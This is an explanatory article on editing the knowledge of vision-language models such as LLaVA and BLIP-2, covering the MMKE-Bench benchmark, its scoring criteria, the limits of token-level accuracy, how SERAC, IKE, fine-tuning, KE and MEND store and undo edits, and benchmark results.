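# Stored examples or changed weights: editing what vision-language models know about gestures, rules and users

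## What is being edited and how an edit is scored

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It usually has three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors, an alignment module that converts those vectors into a form the language model can process, and a large language model that writes the answer. Many editing experiments use LLaVA, whose alignment module is a small feed-forward network, or BLIP-2, which uses a lightweight transformer called Q-Former. A model's knowledge of the world comes from training, and some of it was wrong from the start or is now out of date.

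Knowledge editing means changing a trained model's answers about one piece of knowledge without retraining the model or disturbing its other knowledge. In *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from text-only language models to vision-language models. Their opening example is a model that calls a barrier a ladder. After a successful edit, the model answers "barrier" and its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. The mistake may begin in the vision encoder, the language model or both, so where to repair it is less obvious than in a text-only model.

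Editing methods fall into two broad families. Parameter editors change the model's weights. Some do this by ordinary fine-tuning, while KE and MEND train a second network to compute the change. Stored-example methods keep the new knowledge outside the model. SERAC holds edits in a memory and checks whether any of them applies to each question, while IKE puts the edit into the prompt along with worked demonstrations. SERAC and IKE often score very differently, so a result for one is poor evidence about the other.

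### From triplets to described pictures

Research on editing text-only models mostly treats a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. An edit changes the object, so that (United Kingdom, capital, London) becomes (United Kingdom, capital, Liverpool). *VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) extends this format to images by pairing a picture with the entity it shows, and an edit changes that entity. For example, a photograph of Lionel Messi is now treated as one of Cristiano Ronaldo. Other facts about the man in the picture then come from existing triplets about Ronaldo, so he plays in Saudi Arabia and not in the United States.

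A referee's gesture fits this format badly. Someone who asks what the gesture means may want to know how the referee performs it, what offence it signals, and where play restarts, and these belong together. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MMKE-Bench*, therefore write each piece of knowledge as a pair,

$$k = (i, d),$$

where $i$ is an image and $d$ is a free-text description of what the image shows. For a gesture, $d$ covers both the movement and its effect on the match. An edit turns $k$ into $k_e = (i_e, d_e)$, and both halves can change at once.

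Their benchmark covers three kinds of knowledge. The first, visual entity knowledge, describes several aspects of a particular thing, such as a person, a building or an animal species. In one example, the edit replaces the picture of the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović with one of Wayne Rooney and changes details such as nationality and club.

Visual semantic knowledge is what a gesture, action, sign or relation means, or the rule attached to it. The benchmark has 14 broad categories of it, including referee gestures, traffic police signals, emotions, animal body language and art styles. Du and colleagues note that descriptions of this knowledge emphasize the gesture and don't need to mention the person in the picture. Their main example is the assistant referee's offside signal in soccer. The edit replaces the picture with one of the substitution signal, rewrites the description of the movement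 to match, and moves the restart of play from the position of the foul to the penalty spot. After a successful edit, the model should identify a substitution signal as offside and answer that play restarts from the penalty spot.

User-specific knowledge links a user to something in a picture, such as a pet, a possession, a favourite singer or a former university. Du and colleagues pick a relation from a fixed list and have a language model write a short personal description around it. For a university, the relations include having studied there, worked there or been there on exchange. One item is about a toy puppet and the user's habits with it.

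The entity and gesture edits alter existing knowledge with counterfactual statements, which are false in the real world. The user facts, such as one about someone's puppet, are additions that no pre-trained model could have learned, so there is nothing to overwrite and the edited pair is the same as the original. This difference matters when comparing scores, because a gesture edit has to override whatever the model has already learned about offside.

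Counterfactual content allows the same test items to serve every model, regardless of what it knew before, but it can leave the right answers to related questions undefined. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. If an edit relabels pictures of it as "oboe", nobody can say what the right answer is for a picture of a real oboe. Similarly, the offside edit makes the substitution signal mean offside, but doesn't specify what the genuine offside signal now means or how a referee should announce a substitution. The cultural benchmark avoids this problem by editing only concepts that the model fails to recognise, so that every edit target is true.

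A given model may never have learned the "existing knowledge" being edited, such as the real offside rule, and then the edit is closer to an addition than to a correction. *MMKU-Bench*, a benchmark with more than 25,000 pieces of knowledge, treats learning something unknown and updating something already mastered as separate problems. According to its abstract, earlier work had neglected updating.

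### Four criteria

Du and colleagues score an edit on reliability, locality, generalization and portability, four measures taken from earlier benchmarks. All four scores have the same form, an average over $N$ test questions, numbered $n = 1$ to $N$. The original model is $M_\theta$, the edited model is $M'_\theta$, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

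Reliability is the share of questions about the edited content that the edited model answers as intended:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[M'_\theta(i_n, q_n) = a_n\right]$$

Here $i_n$ is the edited image in test $n$, $q_n$ the question and $a_n$ the intended answer. Every question has to target something the edit changed, and it comes in two versions. Text reliability uses a question that makes sense without a picture, such as "Where does play restart after an offside penalty?" Image reliability gives the model the picture and a question that doesn't name the gesture, such as "Where does play restart after the gesture in the image?" The intended answer to both is the penalty spot. The image version should in principle be harder, because the model has to recognise the signal before it can apply the rule.

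Image generalization repeats the image question with a different picture of the same thing:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[M'_\theta(j_n, q_n) = a_n\right]$$

The question $q_n$ and the answer $a_n$ are the same as in image reliability, and only the photograph $j_n$ is new. For the gesture, this would be another photograph of the same signal, with the same question about where play restarts. An edit that worked only for the original photograph would pass on reliability and fail here. Du and colleagues leave out the matching test with rephrased questions, which other benchmarks include, on the grounds that the knowledge in their benchmark is free-form text.

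Locality is the share of unrelated questions on which the answer stays what it was before the edit:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[M'_\theta(i_n, q_n) = M_\theta(i_n, q_n)\right]$$

The image $i_n$ and the question $q_n$ are now unrelated to the edit. The formula compares the edited model's answer with the original model's, not with a correct answer, so a wrong answer counts as a success if the edit leaves it unchanged. After the offside edit, a text locality question might be "What is the capital of China?", an example from the slides by Du and colleagues. Image locality makes the same comparison using an unrelated picture and a question about it.

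The benchmark takes its text locality questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, and its image locality questions from VLKEB, where Huang and colleagues deliberately chose pictures resembling the entities they had edited. This made the image questions a hard test of entity edits, but they are a weaker test of gesture edits. A question about another entity cannot show whether changing the offside signal has also damaged the model's understanding of the corner-kick signal, where one would expect damage first.

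Portability is the share of questions answered correctly when the edited knowledge must be combined with something else:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[M'_\theta(c_n, q_n) = a_n\right]$$

Here $c_n$ is the image that goes with the question. The "something else" depends on the kind of knowledge. For entities it is a further fact. If an edit changes who designed the Eiffel Tower, the portability question is what year the tower's designer was born, and the model needs the new name to answer it. For gestures and user facts, Du and colleagues join two pictures into one image, which serves as $c_n$, and ask about a visible difference between them. In their example, one assistant referee is signalling offside and another a corner kick, and the question is what colour top the one signalling offside is wearing.

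In that example, the model has to find the right referee and identify a colour, without using the altered rule about the penalty spot. Portability for gestures therefore depends on recognition and on telling two people apart, while portability for entities depends on chaining facts. A difference between the two scores may be due as much to the questions as to the editors.

### Token-level accuracy

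The equals signs in these formulas suggest that an answer is either right or wrong. Most published scores are more lenient. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and token-level accuracy is the fraction of tokens in the intended answer that the model predicts correctly. Du and colleagues use it throughout. *SUIT* (2025), a paper on editing text-only models, gives the usual definition. Take a prompt $x$ and a target answer of $m$ tokens, $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, and let $\hat{y}_t$ be the model's top choice for token number $t$ once it has read $x$ and the correct tokens before that position. Then

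$$\text{token-level accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of positions } t \text{ where } \hat{y}_t = y_t}{m}$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's top choice for the next token when it is given the correct tokens up to that point, even if it would have written something else. The evaluator checks only whether that choice is right. This is called teacher forcing. *KLOD* (2026) follows the same convention, but locality has no target answer, so it measures the fraction of tokens on which the edited and unedited models agree.

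Suppose the intended answer is "the penalty spot" and, for simplicity, each word is one token. A model that still applies the real offside rule might correctly begin with "the", then wrongly predict "place". The evaluator then supplies "the penalty", which makes "spot" easy to predict. The model scores two out of three, or 67%, even though it would have answered "the place of the foul" if it had generated the whole answer itself. Exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, would give it zero.

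Gaps of this size occur in practice. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the last language-model layer of MiniGPT-4, another early vision-language model, its reliability on visual questions was 70.08% by tokens and 0.10% by exact match. For text-only models, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with ordinary generation, with the rest of the test fixed. Every method scored lower when the model had to continue from its own words, because early errors led to later ones, and the weaker methods lost the most. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes teacher forcing as widely adopted in editing evaluations and says the target answers in most editing datasets are typically under five tokens long. With so few tokens, getting one right by chance changes the score a lot. Token-level scores can still be used, with some caution, to rank editors on the same questions,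 but they are a poor guide to how often a user would get the right answer.

### The editor that does nothing

An editor that receives the new knowledge but leaves the model unchanged scores 100 on locality, even though it has failed to make the edit. The edited and original models are identical, $M'_\theta = M_\theta$, so they agree on every locality question. An editor that makes the model answer "the penalty spot" to every question has the opposite problem, since it would score very well on reliability for the offside edit but very badly on locality.

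A plain average of the scoring criteria can rank an unedited model above an edited one. Cheng and colleagues include the unedited model in their results, and on visual questions it scores 0 for reliability and 100 for both text and image locality. Their main table for BLIP-2 has four columns: reliability, rephrased questions, text locality and image locality. The unedited model averages 50 across them. Fine-tuning the last layer got 58% of the answer tokens right but averages 33 because it badly damaged locality.

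The unedited model can also score above zero on reliability. One of the parameter editors that Du and colleagues test fine-tunes only the alignment module. A question without a picture never passes through that module, so the edit cannot change text answers, and text locality was 100 in all of their single-edit tests. This editor's text reliability must therefore be the unedited model's score. With LLaVA-1.5 it was 28.92 on visual semantic knowledge and 42.40 on user-specific knowledge, even though a language model had made up those user facts for the benchmark. The wording of the questions and partial credit for tokens presumably account for most of that. On this evidence, an editor that scores 42 on text questions about a user's pets and possessions has added nothing to what the model could already guess.

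## How each editor stores and applies an edit

Most editors take an edit as a pair, an input and a desired output. For the offside edit, the input, $x_e$, is the picture of the substitution signal with the question "Where does play restart after the gesture in the image?", and the output, $y_e$, is "the penalty spot". The pair omits most of the description Du and colleagues attach to the picture, including how the referee makes the signal, but it is enough to follow the edit through each method.

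### SERAC

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, an editor for text-only language models. SERAC wraps an existing model, the base model, in an edit cache, a scope classifier and a counterfactual model. Each edit adds an entry, $z_e$, to the cache. The entry is usually a question joined to its new answer, so for the offside edit it could be "Where does play restart after the gesture in the image? The penalty spot". Entries can also take other forms, such as "Topic: Jazz Sentiment: Positive", which the paper gives as an edit for making a chatbot speak well of jazz.

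Nothing more happens until someone asks a question, $x'$. The scope classifier $g(z_e, x')$ then estimates the probability that $x'$ falls within the scope of the edit, meaning that the edit should change its answer. It does this separately for every edit in the cache, and SERAC picks the edit with the highest probability. Call that edit $z_e^{*}$ and its probability $\beta$. The answer is

$$\tilde f(x') = \begin{cases} f_{\text{base}}(x') & \text{if } \beta < 0.5 \\ h(z_e^{*}, x') & \text{if } \beta \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

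Here $f_{\text{base}}$ is the base model and $h$ is the counterfactual model, a second language model that receives the cached edit followed by the question. The counterfactual model produces the answer if $\beta$ is at least 0.5; otherwise, the unedited base model does. If the classifier never finds a match, SERAC therefore has no effect on the answers, however many edits are in its cache.

SERAC uses at most one edit per question. Mitchell and colleagues chose this to stop edits from interfering with each other. As a result, when an answer depends on two edits, SERAC can use only one of them.

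They tried two kinds of classifier. One processes the edit and the question together, which is more expressive but means running a network on every pair. The cheaper version, which they mostly use, turns the edit and the question into vectors separately and compares the vectors. It sets

$$\log g(z_e, x') = -\lVert E(z_e) - E(x') \rVert^2,$$

where $E$ is the network that produces the vectors. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a squared distance of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. So this version applies an edit whenever the question lies within a fixed distance of it, and training has to arrange the vectors so that the right questions end up inside that distance.

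Both networks need training before anyone makes an edit. The training data consist of example edits, each with some questions inside its scope and some outside. Questions inside the scope come from human annotators or from automatic rewording, for instance by translating a question into another language and back. Those outside come from annotators or from a search for questions with similar vectors. The classifier learns to give the first group a probability near 1 and the second a probability near 0, by minimizing

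$$\ell_g = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log g(z_e, x_{\text{in}}) + \log\bigl(1 - g(z_e, x_{\text{out}})\bigr)\right].$$

The counterfactual model trains separately, on the in-scope questions and their answers alone:

$$\ell_h = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_h(y_{\text{in}} \mid z_e, x_{\text{in}})\right].$$

Because neither formula contains the base model, the same trained classifier and counterfactual model can work with several base models, and training them does not take more compute when the base model is larger.

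What the classifier learns depends heavily on the out-of-scope examples. In the easier of the two question-answering tests by Mitchell and colleagues, these were random questions, such as which continent a mountain is on. The harder test used near misses. For an edit about which class of ship the USS *Lawrence* belonged to, a near miss is the same question about the USS *Sumner*. For the offside edit, a near miss would be a question about where play restarts after a handball. Training only on questions about mountains and capitals does not require a classifier to tell near misses from questions the edit covers.

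The harder test also had in-scope questions whose answer differs from the one in the edit. An example would be "Is it true that play restarts from the place of the foul after an offside?" The right answer after the edit is "false", and the counterfactual model has to infer that from the cached sentence.

### SERAC with pictures

Cheng and colleagues adapted SERAC to vision-language models, and Huang and colleagues describe such a version in more detail. In Huang and colleagues' version, the scope classifier comes from BERT, an early text-only language model. For BLIP-2, the counterfactual model is OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, and they train all of its layers. The language model inside BLIP-2 is a version of OPT with 2.7 billion parameters, so a question that matches an edit goes to a model about a twentieth of the size. For MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, the counterfactual model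 is Vicuna-7B, which those systems already contain, and they train only its last layer. Du and colleagues ran their benchmark on Huang and colleagues' code and list the same choices.

A text classifier is a poor fit for gestures. Suppose the cache holds only the offside edit and a user asks what the capital of China is. The classifier correctly sends the question to the base model because the wording is nothing like the edit. If the user asks "Where does play restart after an offside penalty?", the classifier has to match "an offside penalty" to the cached sentence, which is easy if the sentence mentions offside but hard if it only says "the gesture in the image".

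Suppose the user shows a picture of the corner-kick signal and asks where play restarts after the gesture in the image. The question has the same wording as the edit, and the classifier cannot detect that the picture is different. It matches the question to the offside edit, and the counterfactual model will probably answer "the penalty spot". Huang and colleagues saw this kind of error with entities, where questions about unrelated but similar pictures had much the same wording as the edits. Cheng and colleagues point out that the training of SERAC and IKE included nothing to protect the answers to unrelated picture questions. Some later memory-based editors match on the picture as well as the text.

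### IKE

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, wanted an editor that would work on models too large to retrain or available only as an online service. Their method, in-context knowledge editing (IKE), puts the new fact into the prompt just before the question. Before the new fact, it adds worked examples, or demonstrations, of how a new fact should and should not affect an answer.

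Each demonstration consists of a new fact, a question and the right answer, in the template "New Fact: … Prompt: …". There are three kinds. In a copy demonstration, the question is exactly the one that the new fact answers. In an update demonstration, that question is reworded. In a retain demonstration, the question is about something else, and the right answer is the original one. The table gives invented examples for the offside edit.

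| Kind | New fact | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Where does play restart after a corner-kick signal? The centre circle | Where does play restart after a corner-kick signal? | The centre circle |
| Update | How many points does a yellow card cost in volleyball? Two | If a volleyball referee shows yellow, how many points does the team lose? | Two |
| Retain | What does the other team get after a travelling signal in basketball? A free throw | What does a red traffic light mean? | Stop |

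The first kind shows the model that a statement in the prompt overrides what it learned in training. The second shows that this also holds when the wording changes, and the third that a new fact is no reason to change other answers. After the last demonstration come the offside rule, again as a new fact, and the user's question, with the answer left blank for the model to complete. With $f$ for the new fact and $C$ for the demonstrations, the aim is to make

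$$P(y_e \mid x, f, C)$$

as high as possible when the question $x$ is within the scope of the edit. When it isn't, the model's answers with $f$ and $C$ in the prompt should stay close to its answers without them. No separate classifier draws this line. The model has to draw it from the examples as it answers.

The demonstrations come from a training set of other edits. A ready-made sentence encoder turns each edit into a vector, and IKE picks the ones closest to the new edit by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. It puts the closest one last, next to the new fact.

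### What the demonstrations did in text-only models

Zheng and colleagues tested IKE mainly on GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, using 2,000 edits from a dataset called CounterFact. They counted a success when the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, which is easier than writing the answer unaided. The right answer is the new one for the edited fact and its paraphrases, but the old one for neighbouring facts, which shared the edited fact's original answer. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on edited facts, paraphrases and neighbouring facts.

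| Prompt | Edited fact | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE, 32 demonstrations | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| Without copy | 100 | 96.9 | 73.9 | 88.6 |
| Without update | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| Without retain | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 | 28.0 |
| Random demonstrations | 100 | 95.8 | 45.0 | 70.3 |
| New fact only | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 |

Copy demonstrations made almost no difference, because GPT-J already repeated a fact from its prompt nearly every time. Retain demonstrations mattered most. Without them, the score on neighbouring facts was 11.5, compared with 37.9 with no demonstrations, presumably because every remaining example showed a new fact changing the answer. Choosing similar demonstrations also helped a lot, while shuffling their order lowered the overall score by less than one point.

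Among the parameter editors in the same test, fine-tuning scored 28.7 overall and MEND scored 63.6. ROME, which finds the layer where a text model appears to store a fact and writes the new fact there, scored 91.5, slightly ahead of IKE. Zheng and colleagues also ran IKE on OPT-175B, which is far larger than the models used in most editing studies, and it scored 94.1. Prompting OPT-175B with only the new fact scored 58.1, so demonstrations were still necessary at that size.

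In the experiments, an old fact counted as forgotten if the edit cut its probability by more than half. This happened in 50.5% of cases with IKE and 99.3% with ROME. With IKE, the loss lasts only as long as the new fact is in the prompt.

Later work on text-only models has kept the three kinds of demonstration. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reran IKE on Llama-2-7B with an older question-answering dataset and reported 99.6% reliability and 64.1% locality, so the weak point was again the effect on unrelated answers. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the three kinds as a way to meet competing demands.

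A poor choice of retain examples can make the edit itself fail, according to *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025), which selects them with a different retriever. In one of its two case studies, IKE failed on both the original question and a paraphrase. The paper says this was probably because the retain examples mixed facts about languages with facts about places. With examples about places only, both answers were right. Two selected cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that an edit about a referee's gesture needs examples about gestures or something close to them.

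### IKE with pictures

For vision-language models, Huang and colleagues use 32 demonstrations, which they find with a small text encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Their template has a question and answer for the new fact, then a question and answer for the prompt, but no place for an image. The demonstrations and the search for similar ones therefore use only text, and only the final question comes with an image.

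For the offside edit, the model receives the picture of the substitution signal, a long text about other edits, the new fact about the penalty spot, and the question. The answer is already in the prompt, a few words before the question, so the model may not need to recognise the gesture to produce it. This makes image reliability an easier test for IKE than for an editor that has to link the picture to the rule. If someone shows the corner-kick signal instead, the model has to work out from the picture that the new fact doesn't apply, and none of its examples shows how to tell one picture from another.

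IKE also has no step for choosing which edit goes into the prompt. Huang and colleagues place the edit before every test question, including unrelated ones. This works with one edit, but a system with hundreds would need a way to find the right one. Zheng and colleagues suggest an external memory that retrieves the relevant edit for each question, which would do part of what SERAC does. Huang and colleagues liken SERAC, when it finds a match, to IKE with a single demonstration, although SERAC answers with the counterfactual model instead of the full vision-language model that IKE uses.

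Far fewer demonstrations are available for gestures than for facts in text. Zheng and colleagues had almost 20,000 training records to search. The training set of Du and colleagues' benchmark has 214 pieces of visual semantic knowledge and 331 of user-specific knowledge. With so few to choose from, the 32 demonstrations closest to a given edit may not be very similar to it.

### Fine-tuning one part of the model

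Fine-tuning is the simplest way to put an edit into the weights. It starts from the loss

$$L = -\log p_W(y_e \mid x_e),$$

which is large when the model with weights $W$ thinks "the penalty spot" an unlikely answer. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_W L$, gives the direction in which each weight would have to move to make the loss larger. Fine-tuning moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction and repeats this several times:

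$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla_W L$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. In practice, Du and colleagues use AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts each weight's step based on that weight's recent gradients.

FT-LLM applies this to the last layer of the language model and freezes everything else. For the offside edit, it raises the probability of "the penalty spot" after the picture and the question. But the last layer directly affects every word the model writes, and the loss doesn't include other questions, so the edit may also make "the penalty spot" likely after a question about corner kicks.

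FT-Alignment changes only the alignment module, which in MiniGPT-4 is a Q-Former, as in BLIP-2. The language model stays the same, so fine-tuning has to change the vectors it receives for the picture until it answers "the penalty spot". A question about offside without a picture bypasses the module, so this method cannot make the text half of the edit. Every other picture passes through the module, including pictures that have nothing to do with soccer.

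Cheng and colleagues suggest that vision components are harder to edit because they only affect the input to the language model, while a change to the model's last layers alters the output directly.

### KE

Fine-tuning uses the gradient as it is. KE (Knowledge Editor) and MEND first pass it through a hypernetwork, a network that outputs changes to another network's weights. The hypernetwork learns from many example edits to produce a good change for each new one.

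KE's hypernetwork is a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence from both ends. According to Huang and colleagues, it receives the gradient together with a text condition that consists of the question, the old answer and the new one. In general form,

$$W' = W + H_\phi\bigl(\nabla_W L,\; x_e,\; y_o \rightarrow y_e\bigr),$$

where $H_\phi$ is the hypernetwork and $y_o$ is the old answer. In the offside example the condition would be the question about where play restarts, with "the place of the foul" changing to "the penalty spot". The condition contains only the text part of $x_e$, so the picture of the substitution signal influences the update only through the gradient.

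Accounts differ on how well KE protects unrelated knowledge. Du and colleagues describe its training as constrained optimization, and Cheng and colleagues write that it takes unrelated picture questions into account. But Huang and colleagues attribute KE's weaker locality partly to its lack of a locality constraint that MEND has. Unless the implementations differ, these descriptions are hard to reconcile.

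### MEND

A hypernetwork that takes in a layer's whole gradient would be very large. If the layer's weight matrix has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, its gradient has $d^2$ numbers, and in some large models $d$ is around 10,000. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), who introduced MEND in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, calculate that even a very simple network that takes in this gradient and outputs a restricted kind of update would need $2d^3$ parameters, which is two trillion for a single matrix when $d$ = 10,000.

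MEND avoids this because the gradient has a simple structure. Let $u$ be the vector that enters a layer for one token, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to what the layer computes from it. The gradient for the weight matrix is then the outer product $\delta u^\top$, which multiplies every entry of $\delta$ by every entry of $u$. For example,

$$\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \delta u^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 6 \\ -1 & 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

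Such a matrix has rank 1, and the two vectors fully determine it. When $d$ is 10,000, the vectors have 20,000 numbers in total, while the matrix has 100 million. The gradient for a whole edit is the sum of these products over the tokens.

MEND's network $g$ takes the two vectors for each token $i$ and returns two new ones of the same sizes:

$$(\tilde u_i, \tilde\delta_i) = g(u_i, \delta_i)$$

The edited weights are

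$$\tilde W = W - \alpha \sum_i \tilde\delta_i \tilde u_i^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size that MEND learns for each layer. This is a single step of gradient descent with an altered gradient.

The network itself is small. It joins $u$ and $\delta$ into one vector $z$ and computes

$$h = z + \sigma\bigl(s_1 \odot (U_1 V_1 z + b) + o_1\bigr),$$

$$g(z) = h + \sigma\bigl(s_2 \odot U_2 V_2 h + o_2\bigr).$$

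The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each product $U_j V_j$ replaces a large matrix and has far fewer parameters. Layers whose weight matrices have the same shape share these parameters, while the scales $s$ and offsets $o$ are specific to each layer. At the start of training, both added terms are zero, so $g(z) = z$ and MEND makes an ordinary gradient step, which training then teaches it to modify.

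In each training round, MEND makes an example edit and measures two things about the edited model. The first is whether it answers a related question $x'_e$ correctly, such as "Who is the UK PM?" after an edit to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" The second is how far its answers to an unrelated question $x_{\text{loc}}$ have moved. The loss is

$$L_{\text{MEND}} = -c \log p_{\tilde W}(y'_e \mid x'_e) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\Vert\, p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\bigr).$$

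The constant $c$ balances the two terms. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the edit leaves the model's predictions on the unrelated question unchanged. Training adjusts the hypernetwork but not the original model's weights.

For the offside edit, a trained MEND computes the gradient for "the penalty spot" once, transforms it and subtracts the result from the weights. The second term of the loss gives MEND, unlike FT-LLM, some protection against side effects. But Mitchell and colleagues draw $x_{\text{loc}}$ at random, so it is very unlikely to be a question about a neighbouring gesture. As with SERAC's easier training data, the editor therefore gets little training in keeping the corner-kick rule intact while changing the offside rule.

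MEND trains in less than a day on a single GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. However, each new base model needs a new hypernetwork. MEND also learns its updates from unedited weights, which becomes a problem when it makes many edits in sequence.

### Settings for gesture edits

Du and colleagues used these settings for visual semantic knowledge:

| Method | What changes or trains | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 |
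|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-LLM | Last layer of the language model | 30 steps per edit | 40 steps per edit | 40 steps per edit |
| FT-Alignment | Alignment module | 30 steps per edit | 30 steps per edit | 30 steps per edit |
| KE | Hypernetwork for the last three language layers | 10,000 training iterations | 10,000 training iterations | 10,000 training iterations |
| MEND | Hypernetwork for the last three language layers | 20,000 training iterations | 30,000 training iterations | 20,000 training iterations |
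| SERAC | Counterfactual model | 20,000 training iterations | 20,000 training iterations | 20,000 training iterations |

The fine-tuning steps make the edit, so each new edit requires them again. KE, MEND and SERAC run their training iterations once, before the first edit. The settings for user-specific knowledge are nearly the same, except that FT-Alignment takes 20 steps on LLaVA-1.5, and MEND and SERAC train for only 10,000 iterations on BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5.

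These editors had far less training data than those in earlier work. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 5,000 entity edits, with 40,000 iterations for MEND and 50,000 for SERAC on the same three models. The gesture training set had only 214 edits, so 20,000 iterations would go through it more than 90 times if each iteration uses one edit. Du and colleagues report that the training losses of SERAC and MEND on this data fell close to zero, which shows that the networks had fitted the 214 examples. This is weak evidence that they can handle the 293 unseen pieces of gesture knowledge in the test. Poor results for the trained editors on gestures could therefore come from a shortage of training data as well as from the methods themselves.

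### Undoing an edit

A league might change the restart rule again, or a user might want the model to forget a pet. With SERAC, removing the entry from the cache restores the old behaviour completely, because the base model never changed. With IKE, leaving the new fact out of the prompt is enough.

Fine-tuning overwrites the old weights, so undoing it requires a copy of them. Huang and colleagues save the affected layers before each single edit and restore them afterwards. If several edits have changed the same layer, restoring the copy from before the first edit also erases the later ones. With KE and MEND, one can instead save the update and subtract it. MEND's update is a sum of outer products, so it can be rebuilt from the vectors $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde\delta_i$ and the step size, which take up much less space than a copy of the layer. However, the editor computed any later edits for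 a model that still contained the removed one, so they may not work as well without it.

| Method | What it stores | What needs training beforehand | What happens at question time | How to undo an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | The edit, as an entry in a cache | A scope classifier and a counterfactual model | The classifier compares the question with each edit; on a match, the counterfactual model answers | Delete the entry |
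| IKE | The edit as text, plus a pool of example edits | Nothing, but it needs a ready-made sentence encoder | The full model answers with demonstrations and the new fact in its prompt | Leave the fact out of the prompt |
| FT-LLM | New weights in the last language layer | Nothing | The edited model answers as usual | Restore a saved copy of the layer |
| FT-Alignment | New weights in the alignment module | Nothing | The edited model answers as usual; the change affects only questions with pictures | Restore a saved copy of the module |
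| KE | New weights in the last three language layers | A hypernetwork that takes the gradient and the text of the edit | The edited model answers as usual | Restore saved weights or subtract a saved update |
| MEND | New weights in the last three language layers | A hypernetwork that transforms the two vectors behind each gradient | The edited model answers as usual | Restore saved weights or subtract the update, rebuilt from its vectors |

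## Benchmark comparisons of single edits

In a single-edit test, the evaluator makes one edit to a fresh copy of the model, asks the test questions and undoes the edit before making the next. This is the easiest setting for an editor because earlier edits cannot interfere. Du and colleagues ran such tests with IKE, SERAC, FT-LLM, FT-Alignment, KE and MEND on three vision-language models from 2023: BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. IKE reproduced the new knowledge best on all three models and for all three kinds of knowledge. SERAC, the other stored-example method, changed almost nothing.

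### Building MMKE-Bench

The benchmark has 2,940 pieces of knowledge and 8,363 images.

| Kind of knowledge | Training items | Test items | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual entity | 636 | 955 | 3,534 |
| Visual semantic | 214 | 293 | 3,201 |
| User-specific | 331 | 511 | 1,628 |

Du and colleagues drew the entities from two existing image collections, MMpedia and OVEN. From MMpedia they kept the most popular tenth of each type, and they used text recognition to discard pictures that showed the entity's name, such as university logos. The descriptions are Wikipedia summaries, which a language model shortened to under 100 words where necessary.

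Gestures took more work because no existing dataset covered them. Du and colleagues took frames of referee signals from demonstration videos on YouTube and Bilibili, and searched Google for images of traffic police signals and animal body language. Textures, emotions, traffic signs and art styles came from existing image datasets. People wrote some of the descriptions, and a language model wrote others. The photographs of pets and possessions used for the user facts came from MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA, two earlier projects on personalizing vision-language models.

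A language model then wrote the counterfactual versions of the entities and gestures. For entities, it was told to change at least four names, leave colours and shapes alone, and keep the changes consistent with each other. In the example in the instructions, Microsoft has its headquarters in Chicago and makes the iPhone. A language model also wrote the reliability and portability questions, and people checked them and corrected wrong answers. According to the instructions, answers to entity questions should be one or two words long, although one of the sample answers has ten words.

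The project page by Du and colleagues differs in places from the version in the conference proceedings. It lists 7,229 images, and it lists lower reliability for MEND and KE on visual semantic edits to BLIP-2. The page's averages match the rows in the proceedings rather than the page's own rows, so the proceedings are probably right.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5

These are the proceedings' results for LLaVA-1.5, in percent.

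| Knowledge | Editor | Text reliability | Image reliability | Image generalization | Text locality | Image locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual entity | IKE | 63.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 68.3 | 17.4 | 51.3 |
| | SERAC | 35.7 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 40.2 |
| | FT-LLM | 53.9 | 49.5 | 49.3 | 77.7 | 17.6 | 41.2 |
| | FT-Alignment | 35.7 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 100.0 | 9.2 | 37.6 |
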